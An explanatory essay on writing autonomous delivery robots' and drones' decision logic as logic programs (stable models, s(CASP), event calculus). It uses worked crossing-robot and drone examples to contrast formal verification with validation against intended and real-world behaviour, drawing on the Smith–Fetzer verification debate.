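# Checking that autonomous delivery systems behave as their logic specifications say

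## How a delivery system is written as a logic program

A delivery robot carries parcels or meals to a customer with no driver on board. Some roll along the pavement at about walking pace, and others fly. The robot's software turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, decides what to do next, and drives the motors. Engineers can write the deciding part as a sequence of commands in an ordinary programming language or as a *logic program*, a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions, such as that the robot should now cross the road.

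A logic program of this kind is also a *specification*, a written statement of required behaviour. Lifschitz (2019), in *Answer Set Programming*, a textbook on one branch of the field, uses the phrase "executable specification" for programs in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and leaves the computer to find one by automated reasoning. An inspector can therefore read the same few lines that a delivery robot runs. Those lines may still fail to express the *intended behaviour*, meaning what the people responsible want the robot to do, whether or not they have written it down. The robot may also fail to do what the lines prescribe when it is on a real road.

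### Facts and rules

Take a robot that has to cross a road at a crossing with a signal. At moment 1 its software might hold these facts:

```
at_kerb(1).
green(1).
camera_ok(1).
```

The robot is at the kerb, the signal is green and the camera is working. The number in brackets is the moment, and a full stop ends each statement. Two rules then settle whether to go:

```
cross(T) :- at_kerb(T), green(T), not obstacle(T).
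obstacle(T) :- detected(T).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The capital letter marks `T` as a variable, so each rule applies to every moment. If we leave the exact meaning of "not" for later, the first rule means that the robot should cross at moment T if it is at the kerb, the signal is green and there is no obstacle. The second means that there is an obstacle at moment T if the camera software has detected one. Programmers call the part of a rule before `:-` the *head* and the part after it the *body*.

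If a program contains no "not", the computer derives its conclusions by starting with the facts and repeatedly adding the head of any rule whose whole body it already has, until it can add nothing new. For instance, given the fact `detected(1)`, it would add `obstacle(1)`.

### From sensor to motor

On a moving robot, other software produces the facts from sensor readings. The rules derive an action from those facts, the motors carry it out, and the sensors then supply new readings for the next round. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to control a simulated drone.

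The step from reading to fact can be very small. *Making Robots Play by the Rules* (2025) connects CLIPS, a rule engine, to the robot software ROS 2, and includes an example with a toy "turtle" that sends out its coordinates as messages. A rule picks up each message, compares the coordinates with limits of 1 and 10, and adds the fact `turtle-out-of-bounds` if the turtle has strayed past them. (CLIPS rules issue commands, such as printing a line or deleting a message, so they are not a logic program in the sense used here. The translation from reading to fact works the same way.)

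The crossing rules therefore use only *beliefs*, which are facts that the program stores about the world and that may be false. The rules don't include one for waiting. In this design, the motor software keeps the robot still unless the rules derive `cross(T)`.

### What "not" means

In a logic program, `not obstacle(T)` holds when the computer cannot derive `obstacle(T)` from the facts and rules, whereas "there is no obstacle" in ordinary speech is a claim about the road. Treating a statement as false because it cannot be derived is called *negation as failure*. Lifschitz suggests reading such a "not" as "there is no evidence that", which makes the crossing rule much easier to judge. Read this way, the rule is that the robot should cross if it is at the kerb, the signal is green, and there is no evidence of an obstacle.

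There is a circle to get out of here. What the computer can derive depends on which "not" conditions hold, and which of those hold depends on what the computer can derive. In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, gave a definition that deals with this by guessing and checking:

1. Guess a set M of statements, meant to be everything that is true.
2. Delete every rule whose body contains "not B" for some statement B in M. The guess rules it out.
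3. In the rules that remain, strike out the "not" conditions. The guess makes them true.
4. No negation is left, so accumulate conclusions from the facts as before. If the result is M again, M is a *stable model* of the program, also called an *answer set*.

At moment 1, one guess for M is the three facts above and `cross(1)`. Since `obstacle(1)` is not in M, the crossing rule stays, shortened to `cross(1) :- at_kerb(1), green(1)`. Accumulation then gives the three facts and `cross(1)`. This is the same set as M, so M is stable and the robot crosses. If the camera software had also supplied `detected(1)`, every stable model would contain `obstacle(1)`. Step 2 would then delete the crossing rule, and the robot would stay where it was.

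### A dead camera

At moment 2 the camera has failed and a van is coming. The robot is still at the kerb and the signal is still green, so the facts are `at_kerb(2)` and `green(2)`. They don't include `camera_ok(2)`, or `detected(2)`, since the failed camera can't detect the van.

If we guess the set {`at_kerb(2)`, `green(2)`, `cross(2)`}, the crossing rule again loses its "not" condition, because the set does not contain `obstacle(2)`. Accumulation then returns the same set, so the guess is stable and the robot drives out in front of the van.

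Ordinary logic would also allow the set {`at_kerb(2)`, `green(2)`, `obstacle(2)`}, which satisfies both rules and describes an obstacle that the camera missed and a robot that stays put. Neither set contains a smaller one that satisfies them, so minimality cannot decide between the two. Lifschitz, in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming*, explains the choice between two such sets in a small program with the same structure by treating rules as ways to generate statements. The only rule that could generate `obstacle(2)` needs `detected(2)`, which is missing, so the set containing `obstacle(2)` is not stable, even though it describes what is actually on the road at this crossing.

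The repair is to make the robot establish that the road is clear:

```
cross(T) :- at_kerb(T), green(T), clear(T).
clear(T) :- camera_ok(T), not detected(T).
```

At moment 1 the camera works and has detected nothing, so `clear(1)` follows, and from it `cross(1)`. At moment 2 `not detected(2)` still holds, but the rule for `clear(2)` also requires `camera_ok(2)`, which no fact or rule supplies. The only stable model is {`at_kerb(2)`, `green(2)`}, which does not contain `cross(2)`, so the robot waits.

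With the robot at the kerb and the signal green, the two versions compare as follows.

| Camera working | Obstacle detected | First version (`not obstacle`) | Second version (`clear`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | crosses | crosses |
| yes | yes | waits | waits |
| no | no | crosses | waits |
| no | yes, say from an old image | waits | waits |

The two versions differ in one case out of four, and testing them only with a working camera would never reveal it. The second version still relies on missing evidence, but only when it believes the camera is working, which is more defensible. If a working camera fails to pick out a grey van in the rain, there is no `detected(T)` and the robot crosses. `camera_ok(T)` is also a belief, based on whatever self-test the camera has.

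### Several models, no models, and constraints

Each version of the crossing program has exactly one stable model for any set of sensor facts, because no statement in it depends on itself. Other programs are less tidy. Gelfond and Lifschitz point out that the single rule `p :- not p` has no stable model. Guess that p is false and the rule derives it; guess that p is true and step 2 deletes the only rule that could support it. A pair of rules that block each other has two stable models. Suppose a robot can pass a skip on the pavement on either side:

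```
left :- not right.
right :- not left.
```

One stable model is {`left`} and the other is {`right`}. Lifschitz compares this to equations that have several roots or none. Having several stable models is convenient in planning, because each can represent one workable plan. A controller that has to act now also needs a way to choose one.

A *constraint* is a rule with no head. It throws out every stable model in which its body holds, so adding `:- left.` to the pair above leaves only {`right`}. This makes constraints look like the natural way to write prohibitions, and a cautious engineer might add one to the first version of the crossing program:

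```
:- cross(T), not camera_ok(T).
```

The constraint "Never cross without a working camera" leaves the program with no stable model at moment 2. The program had only one, and the constraint eliminates it because it contains `cross(2)` without `camera_ok(2)`. The program then gives no answer, so it does not derive that the robot should wait. What the robot does next depends on how its motor software is programmed to handle a missing answer.

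The constraint works as intended only if the rules leave open whether the robot crosses. Clingo, a widely used system for running such programs, has *choice rules* for this purpose. If `{cross(T)} :- at_kerb(T), green(T).` replaces the original crossing rule, there are two candidate models at moment 2, one with `cross(2)` and one without it, and the constraint removes the one with the dangerous crossing. However, the program then permits the robot to cross at moment 1 without requiring it to.

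### Asking the program a question

The same rules behave differently depending on the system that runs them. In Prolog, the oldest logic programming language (first implemented in 1972), the user submits a query such as `?- cross(2)` and the system works backwards from it. With the first version of the crossing program, it checks the kerb, checks the signal, tries and fails to prove `obstacle(2)`, and so answers yes. Prolog tries rules and facts in the order they appear in the file. *A Temporal Planning Framework for Multi-Agent Systems via LLM-Aided Knowledge Base Management* (2025), which uses Prolog to store knowledge about robots, gives an example with two available robots, where the system first tries the one listed first. Order can matter much more than that, because some orderings may make the search loop forever. The `left` and `right` rules would loop in any order.

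*Answer set programming* (ASP) is logic programming in which the solutions are the program's stable models. An ASP system such as clingo searches for complete stable models without being given a query. Before searching, it replaces the variables with all the relevant constants, a step known as *grounding*. The order of the rules does not affect their meaning. Grounding can require a lot of computation, however. Lifschitz gives the example of a rule with three variables that each range from 0 to n, which produces (n + 1)³ copies. Lifschitz also gives a two-line program that counts upwards in twos without limit, which clingo never finishes grounding. A robot's clock also counts upwards without limit, so anyone who uses clingo for the crossing has to fix a last moment or ground one moment at a time.

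*Constraint Answer Set Programming without Grounding* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2018) presents s(CASP), which starts from a query, as Prolog does, but keeps to the stable models of ASP and skips grounding. The system returns a *partial* stable model, holding only what the answer needs, together with a justification. For `?- cross(2)` under the first version, the justification would contain three reasons to cross: being at the kerb, a green light, and no obstacle, which is inferred from the lack of a detection. A reader who knows that the camera was dead can see which line is at fault.

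What most sets s(CASP) apart from Prolog is how it handles "not". For each predicate it constructs a *dual*, a set of rules for when the statement is false. Slightly simplified, the duals for the first version of the crossing program are:

```
not cross(T) :- not at_kerb(T).
not cross(T) :- at_kerb(T), not green(T).
not cross(T) :- at_kerb(T), green(T), obstacle(T).
not obstacle(T) :- not detected(T).
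```

Suppose the program contains only the facts of moment 2, and we query when the robot does *not* cross. Prolog finds a moment when the robot does cross, so the negated query fails and Prolog answers no, which is easy to misread as "there is no such moment". s(CASP) uses the duals to return a usable answer, every T other than 2. It also checks the program's constraints after each query, so it doesn't accept a partial model that violates a prohibition elsewhere in the file. It can also handle rules that block each other, such as `left` and `right`. *An Approach to the Abstract Interpretation of Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2026) explains that a system of this type produces the alternative models when a loop passes through an even number of negations, as it does here.

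### Poole's proposal

Specifying a robot's behaviour in this way goes back at least to *Logic Programming for Robot Control* (Poole, 1995), which argues that logic can express moment-to-moment control. Many researchers at the time assumed it could not, although they had long used logic for high-level planning and languages such as Golog were appearing for that purpose. Poole treats a controller as a function from everything the sensors have delivered so far to what the motors should do now, so it can be written as rules in which the inputs imply the output.

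Poole allowed only programs in which no statement depends on itself and no rule refers to the future. Such a program has a single stable model, which suits a controller because a robot cannot do "left or right" without doing one of them. The rules may refer to the past, much as in the event calculus, a logical notation for what events change and what persists. Running them as plain Prolog would mean searching the whole past again at every step, which Poole called hopelessly inefficient. The controller instead stores the latest value of everything the rules use from the past, and these stored values are the robot's state.

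In the worked example, a robot in a maze always tries to go east. It has a compass, an obstacle sensor in front and another on its right, and it controls only its steering. When its way is blocked, its desired direction turns 90 degrees to the left. When the right side is free and the robot is not already heading east, the desired direction turns 90 degrees to the right. Other rules steer the robot towards the desired direction whenever its compass heading is more than 5 degrees off.

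Poole then wrote the maze in the same language. The maze program takes the steering command as its input, turns the robot by 10 degrees per unit of time, moves it forward, and works out which sensors would come on. Together, the two programs form a simulation, which ran at more than 20 steps per second on a processor of the time. The same robot rules could control a physical machine if real sensors and motors replaced the maze program. Poole did not do this, and described the paper as a proposal and an initial feasibility study.

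Writing both sides in one language pays off at the road crossing too. Add one rule about the surroundings, and the van as a fact:

```
detected(T) :- vehicle(T), camera_ok(T).
vehicle(2).
```

The robot's own rules must not mention `vehicle(T)`, because no sensor supplies it. Under the first version of the crossing rules, the combined program's stable model contains both `vehicle(2)` and `cross(2)`, which means a collision. The robot's rules alone could not have revealed this, because they cannot express a vehicle that is present but undetected. Under the second version, the model contains `vehicle(2)` but not `cross(2)`. This result depends on the new rule being true of the actual camera, and the rule optimistically assumes that a working camera detects every vehicle.

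### Who writes robots this way now

A recent descendant of Poole's idea is the simulator that Skvortsov, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Robots*, built for Logica, a logic programming language that translates into database queries. Robots find their way through labyrinths on a screen. Once per time step each robot runs its program, which takes in a sensor predicate and a memory predicate and puts out the desired engine speeds and an updated memory. A complete obstacle-avoiding robot takes eleven lines. It averages the angles of its radar rays, weighting each by the distance to whatever the ray hits, so that the average f points towards open space. It then sets the engines:

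left engine = 0.5 − f + 0.1  
right engine = 0.5 + f

A positive f slows the left side and speeds up the right, so the robot turns left. The extra 0.1 keeps the robot from getting stuck when the view is symmetrical. The program has no counterpart to `camera_ok(T)`, so it does not handle radar failure. In harder levels, robots pool their memories to map a labyrinth and find the shortest way home. Skvortsov and colleagues present the platform partly as a teaching tool.

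Other systems use logic more narrowly. In *Mind the Gaps* (2025), simulated vehicles on a road grid query traffic rules in Prolog to check whether an action is allowed, while separate software moves them. *Logic programming for deliberative robotic task planning* (Meli, Nakawala and Fiorini, 2023) surveys 114 papers that apply logic programming to real robotic systems. It counts temporal and probabilistic logics as logic programming, along with Prolog and clingo. The survey focuses on task planning, which means choosing a sequence of elementary operations, and uses the example of a surgical robot that moves coloured rings between pegs.

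Poole's maze, the Logica labyrinths, the road grid and the s(CASP) drone are all simulations, and the crossing program is an illustration that doesn't come from any company's software. None of them is evidence that any company specifies its street delivery robots as logic programs.

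## What it means for the specification to be correct

Someone who calls a delivery robot's logic program "correct" may be claiming any of three things:

- The conclusions follow from the rules. Whenever the computer derives `cross(T)`, the facts and rules support it.
- The rules match the intended behaviour. A robot that obeyed them perfectly would do what the people responsible want.
- The machine does what the rules conclude. On a real road, the sensors supply true facts and the motors carry out the action that the rules derive from them.

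A program can satisfy one of these and fail another. In the first version of the crossing program, `cross(2)` followed from the rules but sent a robot with a dead camera out in front of a van, so the rules were at fault. The repaired version may be exactly what its engineers wanted, but a robot running it will still drive out if a working camera misses the van. Even with good rules and true facts, a bug in the reasoning software could cause the same collision by producing a `cross(T)` that the rules and facts don't support.

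Engineers use *verification* to mean showing that one formal object, such as a program, satisfies another, such as a property, and *validation* to mean checking that a formal object expresses what people intended. A computer can verify that a conclusion follows from a set of rules, but someone has to look at what the rules imply and judge whether they wanted that, since some intentions may exist only in people's heads. To check that the robot does what the rules conclude, engineers can verify a mathematical model of the robot and the street, but they also need measurements and trials to find out whether the model is accurate.

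The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a scheme by Primiero in which a system can be correct in providing the functions its specification requires, in doing what its algorithm is meant to do, and in executing its program properly on the hardware. In all three, the specification is taken as given. A logic program that doubles as its own specification meets that specification automatically, whatever its rules are, so for such a program the scheme leaves out the most important question, whether the rules themselves are correct.

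### A drone with a guarantee

The simulated s(CASP) drone is a good test of these distinctions. Kimbrell and colleagues (June 2026) write that its decisions are "guaranteed to be correct and explainable" because they rest on commonsense reasoning. Their system, VECSR-A, adapts one that *VECSR* (2025) demonstrated in simulated apartments.

The drone flies in a city built in Unreal Engine 5, a video game engine. A user names a task, such as delivering a package. In each round of its control loop, the software sends s(CASP) the query `?- choose_action(Action, CurrentState, GoalState).` s(CASP) returns a list of possible actions with a justification for each, and the system carries out one.

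Kimbrell and colleagues gave the drone five tasks:

- photograph an unknown object until it can identify it;
- look for debris on a building;
- find vehicles in a no-driving zone;
- spray garden beds, but not when people are too close;
- pick up an item and deliver it to a truck.

It completed all five. The delivery took 39 seconds for five actions, or just under eight seconds each, including about 1.3 seconds of reasoning per action. The other tasks needed almost the same reasoning time. Kimbrell and colleagues accept that this may be too slow for falling debris or fast vehicles.

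They also tested three components separately, with ten scenarios for each. The movement component always reached its target, and the component that suggests actions always found the right next step. The component that decides which actions are legal judged ten actions in each scenario and got all 100 right. These are good results, but a component that failed in a quarter of all situations would still pass ten randomly chosen ones about 6% of the time, and the paper does not explain how they selected the scenarios.

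The drone did not have to recognise anything. Its facts came from the simulator's *ground truth*, the simulator's own record of what is where, and Kimbrell and colleagues state that the implementation "assumes perfect perception". For a decision to be correct in the everyday sense, this and several other premises have to hold:

| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| s(CASP) derives only what follows from the rules and facts | The design of s(CASP), and justifications that a reader can check |
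| The rules express what people want the drone to do | Five completed tasks and thirty component trials |
| The facts are true | The simulator supplies them from its own record |
| The system picks a suitable action from those that s(CASP) returns | Five completed tasks |
| The action has the expected effect, and nothing important changes in the meantime | The behaviour of the simulated city |

Only the first premise has support strong enough that it could justify the word "guaranteed", and only if the s(CASP) software has no relevant bugs. The guarantee therefore supports the claim that the conclusions follow from the rules. The trials are some evidence that the rules match the intended behaviour. They provide very little evidence about whether a physical drone would act according to those conclusions, because they involved neither a physical drone nor a fallible camera.

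Kimbrell and colleagues also write that if the system cannot produce a correct and executable plan, it produces none. A plan that passes may still not do what people want, because s(CASP) can only test it against the rules and constraints in its program. If nobody wrote a rule down, a plan that breaks it will pass.

### Two rules that differ from their descriptions

To show how constraints work, Kimbrell and colleagues define an unsafe location and then forbid the drone to be in one:

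```
unsafe(X) :- on_fire(X), no_fly_zone(X).
:- drone_location(X), unsafe(X).
```

With a comma between its conditions, the first rule makes a location unsafe only if it is on fire *and* in a no-fly zone. Suppose the program contains `no_fly_zone(airfield)` and `drone_location(airfield)`, and nothing is burning. The computer cannot derive `on_fire(airfield)`, so it cannot derive `unsafe(airfield)` either, and the constraint allows the drone to hover over the airfield. It also allows the drone to fly into a burning warehouse outside the no-fly zone.

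The intention was almost certainly that either condition should be enough. That takes two rules:

```
unsafe(X) :- on_fire(X).
unsafe(X) :- no_fly_zone(X).
```

This mistake is easy to make because the comma in an English list of unsafe places ("fires, no-fly zones") works more like "or". s(CASP) would not catch it. If a user asked whether the airfield is *not* unsafe, the system would answer yes, with the justification that there is no evidence of a fire there. Every step would be valid. A reader who knew about no-fly zones might well spot the mistake, but then the reader would be doing the validation, not s(CASP).

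This rule is an illustration from the paper's introduction to s(CASP), and Kimbrell and colleagues do not present it as part of the drone's program. The second example comes from their description of the drone itself. With A for the action, S for the current state and G for the goal state, it amounts to this:

```
choose_action(A, S, G) :- suggest(A, S, G), legal_action(A, S).
choose_action(A, S, _) :- legal_action(A, S).
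```

The underscore stands for any value. According to the text, the drone first looks for a suggested action that is also legal, and it chooses from all the legal actions only if there is no suggestion. The second rule omits this condition, so it accepts every legal action in every state.

When the drone is above the delivery point with a parcel, dropping the parcel is both suggested and legal, while flying north is only legal. The first rule yields `drop_off`. The second yields both `drop_off` and `fly_north`, which are equally good answers to the query in the logic. If the surrounding software always takes the first answer, and s(CASP) tries the rules in the order printed, the drone drops the parcel and the program behaves as described. However, the text says only that the system "selects one" of the actions returned. A system that selected at random could keep the drone flying with the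 parcel on board, and each of its decisions would still follow from the rules.

The fallback needs a condition of its own:

```
choose_action(A, S, G) :- legal_action(A, S), not has_suggestion(S, G).
has_suggestion(S, G) :- suggest(A, S, G).
```

The English sentence doesn't make clear what the drone should do when every suggestion is illegal. Suppose the only suggestion is to fly forward, and a wall makes that illegal. With this repair, the first rule fails because the action is illegal, and the fallback fails because there *is* a suggestion, so the drone gets no action. If the engineers would rather have it try something else, they can add `legal_action(A, S)` to the body of the last rule, so that only legal suggestions block the fallback. The people responsible have to decide which behavior they want, since hovering may be better near people and trying another route may be better in an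 empty field.

Kimbrell and colleagues print only fragments of the program, with dots marking omitted rules, and the drone did complete its deliveries, so the missing code may well handle the selection properly. The printed rules still show how a conclusion can follow validly from a rule that differs from the paper's description of it.

### Smith's argument about models

The gap between the drone's guarantee and a real drone's behaviour is an instance of a much older problem. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, starts with a false alarm in October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith sees no reason to think that a proof of the software's correctness would have prevented the alarm.

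Every program relies on a *model*, a simplified picture of the world. The designers of a traffic light might model a vehicle as a quantity of metal that needs a certain time to cross a junction. But bicycles often contain too little metal to trigger the detector, and Smith once saw a tractor that was only halfway across when the light for the other road turned green. In both cases, the lights may have done exactly what their designers specified. Programmers base the program and the specification on the same model, so a proof that the program satisfies the specification cannot show that the model omits tractors.

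Smith would therefore say that such a proof shows "relative consistency" between two formal descriptions rather than "correctness". The specification itself can be wrong. Suppose it requires two numbers whose product is C, and a program returns 1 and 14 when C is 14. The program satisfies the specification, although the specification's author wanted 2 and 7. If the author then forbids the number 1, a program can still return −1 and −14.

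In Smith's example of a milk-delivery system, the specification asks for one delivery to each store by the shortest total route, and the program lists the turns and stops. A proof would compare the two. The drone's rules and the crossing program have no separate specification, because the same text serves as both specification and program. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, a reply to Smith, points out that programs in declarative languages blur the distinction between the two. For a logic program, proving even relative consistency requires someone to write a second statement of what the program should do.

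Smith also argues that simulation cannot test the match between model and world, because people build simulators from models too. This seems right about VECSR-A, except that a simulator can contain details the rule writers overlooked, and these may cause the rules to fail in simulation. Hazards missing from both the rules and the simulator will stay hidden until the machine operates in the real world.

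### Fetzer and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that deduction can establish an algorithm's properties because an algorithm is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is part of a physical chain of causes, so what it will do is an empirical matter. In his view, a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

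In an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, since researchers in the field did not promise absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer replied that he was criticizing the position of Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, who had written in 1969 that deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it.

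Barwise (1989) quoted Hoare's sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* to try to calm the dispute. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that the quotation had omitted the phrase "in any given environment". Barwise answered that "environment" is ambiguous. Hoare's claim can be true if the word means a mathematical description of the surroundings, but Fetzer's objection applies if it means the physical surroundings.

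Barwise himself regarded verification as applied mathematics, no more impossible than using geometry to measure a field. A theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits it. Barwise thought that models of computers fit rather well, because people design computers and know how they work. Models of a computer's surroundings and users fit much less well. Barwise therefore distinguished *program correctness*, meaning that the program carries out its algorithm, from *computer system correctness*, meaning that the machine performs its real-world task. A delivery robot's customers and neighbours care about computer system correctness, which depends on pedestrians, weather and vans as well as on chips.

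In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, McCarthy (1989) makes a similar distinction between two kinds of specification. An *illocutionary* specification relates a program's inputs to its outputs and internal data, while a *perlocutionary* one describes effects in the world. McCarthy took the terms from the philosophy of language, where they distinguish commanding someone to do something from getting them to do it. For a program that directs aircraft at an airport, an illocutionary specification might require it to clear a plane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. The perlocutionary specification is that the planes land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, working radios and pilots who follow instructions.

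For the crossing robot, a specification of the first kind could be "derive `cross(T)` only if `camera_ok(T)` is among the facts and `detected(T)` is not", and one of the second kind could be "never drive into the path of a vehicle". McCarthy thought a theory of the relevant part of the world could connect the two. If the program meets the first specification and the theory is true, the second holds as well. This answers Smith and Fetzer more usefully than a general defence of proof, because it shows that the assumptions about cameras and vans belong in the theory, though it leaves open whether they are true.

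Ladkin offers a way to isolate the assumption that the hardware works. Instead of proving that a system satisfies a requirement P, engineers can prove "either the hardware is faulty or P". If P then fails, they know to look for a fault in the hardware rather than the software. The method works less well for perception, because a camera may miss a grey van in the rain without having any fault that an engineer could repair. Ladkin agrees that requirements are the weak point, and knows of no similar method for them.

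Ladkin rejects Smith's view that every abstraction distorts its subject. "My jacket is red" is true whether or not the speaker mentions the jacket's size. Likewise, `green(1)` can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the crossing. But this argument does not resolve the case of the moon over Greenland, where the trouble came from something the model omitted.

The claim that nobody can verify a running program is also too strong if taken literally. Ladkin (2019) gives a counterexample in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list. If the specification is always true as a matter of logic, every program satisfies it on any hardware. Such a specification would be useless for a delivery robot, though, because it rules out no behaviour.

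The two sides agreed more than their language suggested. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, a message posted to an online discussion group in February 1990, Fetzer denied that proofs absolutely guarantee performance but accepted them as inconclusive evidence and as one method among several. Charlie Martin, who had been defending verification against him, could disagree with "effectively none of it". Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter, came very close to Smith's conclusion when she later wrote, in a column quoted by egdaylight, that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models".

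Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's objection works only against people who think proof lets them abandon testing. At least one person, McCarthy, partly fit this description. He wrote in a draft that the goal of verification was to eliminate the testing of programs on individual cases, but he also listed there what can still go wrong after a proof: the machine may break, its manual may be inaccurate, the compiler or the proof checker may contain errors, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted.

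### Building the right system

In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, the computer scientist André Platzer distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). He treats checking whether a model fits reality as part of validation. If the model's assumptions fail, the result can be "a true, undeniable proof, which just does not apply to reality". Engineers can also formalise the wrong safety requirement and prove that instead.

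Trying to prove something can expose both kinds of mistake. Platzer's group built a controller for a ground robot and proved that it would avoid moving obstacles. Colleagues who tried it were frustrated that it kept away from narrow doorways, which nobody had programmed it to do. The proof had uncovered a consequence of the model's assumptions. The model allowed obstacles to move anywhere, so one could come round a corner too fast for the robot to see it in time, and a robot that had to be provably safe could not take that risk. Platzer's industrial partners confirmed that the controller was not too cautious for the conditions in which they meant to use it.

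Platzer's colleagues also check models by trying to prove simple statements that should be true. Trying to prove that every no-fly zone is unsafe, for example, would have exposed the mistake in the printed rule for `unsafe(X)`.

Checking whether a drone obeys aviation law raises both of Platzer's questions. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) discusses a project by Webster and colleagues that checked a model of an unmanned aircraft against Britain's Rules of the Air. The project formalised three short passages of the rules, which run to about 15,000 words. One passage requires two aircraft that approach head-on, with a danger of collision, to turn right. Someone has to define "head-on" and "danger" before a computer can check the model against this rule. Sogokon and colleagues explain that the result is useful only if the formal version keeps the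 rule's intended meaning and the model is faithful to the actual aircraft.

The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel whose functions have all been formally verified, still test it. Paulson asked one of them, Gerwin Klein, what was left to test. Klein's list includes code that is assumed to be correct in the proof, configurations that the proof does not cover, timing, and how the kernel works with other software. It also includes the verified code itself, which they test to confirm that the interface is the one its designers intended.

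## Questioning and testing the rules

The crossing program's engineers can check whether its rules express what they meant, even without a second formal statement to compare the program with. They can have the computer search for a situation in which something bad happens, or pick situations themselves and write down the right result for each beforehand.

### Events and a locked parcel

Each crossing rule concerns a single moment, but a requirement such as "the parcel stays locked until the recipient is identified" also depends on what happened earlier. The *event calculus* is designed for such requirements. An *event* is something that happens at a time point, such as a customer pressing a button. A *fluent* is a property that can change, such as whether the lid is locked, and is true or false at every time point.

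Engineers write down which events start a fluent and which events end it. A few general rules, the same for every application, then settle what is true when. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, showed how to run these rules in s(CASP). Slightly simplified, the essential ones are:

```
holdsAt(F, T) :- initiallyP(F), not stoppedIn(0, F, T).
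holdsAt(F, T2) :- happens(E, T1), initiates(E, F, T1),
                  T1 #< T2, not stoppedIn(T1, F, T2).
stoppedIn(T1, F, T2) :- happens(E, T), terminates(E, F, T),
                        T1 #< T, T #< T2.
```

In words, a fluent holds if it held at the start or an earlier event started it, and no event has ended it since. (`#<` means "less than", for times that need not be whole numbers.) Because of the "not", a fluent persists unless there is evidence that something ended it, so nobody has to write that a locked lid is still locked a second later. For quantities that change steadily, such as battery charge, the calculus also has *trajectories*, formulas for the value between events.

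The rules for the robot's parcel compartment could then be:

```
initiallyP(locked).
initiates(code_ok, identified, T).
initiates(close_lid, locked, T).
terminates(open_lid, locked, T).
terminates(close_lid, identified, T).
happens(open_lid, T) :- happens(button, T), holdsAt(identified, T).
```

The rules look reasonable. A correct code identifies the recipient, and the button opens the lid only for an identified recipient. Closing the lid locks it and ends the identification, so the next customer has to enter a new code.

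### Searching for a way in

The obvious query to run in s(CASP) is whether the lid can be unlocked when nobody counts as identified. It can't, because only closing the lid ends an identification, and closing the lid also locks it. But the query relies on the program's own fluent `identified`, so if the rules make an identification last too long, the query won't detect the error.

Asking about events that a bystander could see is safer. For example, after the robot leaves one address, can the lid open at the next one without anyone entering a new code?

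```
code_between(T1, T2) :- happens(code_ok, T), T1 #< T, T #< T2.

?- happens(depart, T1), happens(open_lid, T2),
   T1 #< T2, not code_between(T1, T2).
```

To answer this, s(CASP) needs a *narrative*, a list of events. Let the robot leave the first address at time 30, and let a stranger press the button at time 50. With only these two events the query fails, because nobody has ever entered a code. What happened before time 30 is open, though, and this is where *abduction* comes in, which means reasoning from a result back to assumptions that would produce it. The programmer marks some statements as abducible:

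```
happens(depart, 30).
happens(button, 50).
happens(code_ok, 10) :- early_code.
happens(close_lid, 20) :- early_close.
#abducible early_code.
#abducible early_close.
```

s(CASP) may now assume `early_code` or its absence, whichever helps to answer the query, and likewise `early_close`. Internally, each abducible is a pair of rules that block each other, like the `left` and `right` rules for passing a skip.

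This time the query succeeds, on the assumption that a correct code arrived at time 10 and the lid did not close at time 20. The first customer typed the code and then walked away without opening the lid. The robot drove off with the identification still in force, and the stranger could take the next parcel. The justification, put into English, would be:

```
the lid opens at 50, because
    someone presses the button at 50, and
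    the recipient counts as identified at 50, because
        a correct code arrives at 10 (assumed), and
        there is no evidence that the identification ends
        between 10 and 50, because
            there is no evidence that the lid closes at 20 (assumed)
```

Every step is valid, so s(CASP) reports no error. A person who reads the last three lines can see that the program ends an identification at the wrong event. It should end when the robot leaves, so the engineers add `terminates(depart, identified, T).` The query then fails for this narrative, but it may still succeed for others.

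### The dead camera

Abduction also finds the fault in the first version of the crossing program, where the robot drives out if its camera has failed. The query needs the rule about the surroundings introduced earlier, `detected(T) :- vehicle(T), camera_ok(T).`, and a moment at which both the vehicle and the camera are open questions:

```
at_kerb(3).
green(3).
#abducible vehicle(3).
#abducible camera_ok(3).

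?- cross(3), vehicle(3).
```

The query describes only the harm, a robot crossing in front of a vehicle, and does not mention the camera. To derive `cross(3)`, s(CASP) has to show that there is no detection. When a vehicle is present, this is possible only if the camera is not working, so the answer includes that assumption. In the second version of the rules, `cross(3)` also requires `camera_ok(3)`, which contradicts the assumption, so the query has no answer.

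The result depends on the rule about the surroundings. If that rule were `detected(T) :- vehicle(T).`, which assumes that cameras never fail, the same query would find nothing wrong with either version.

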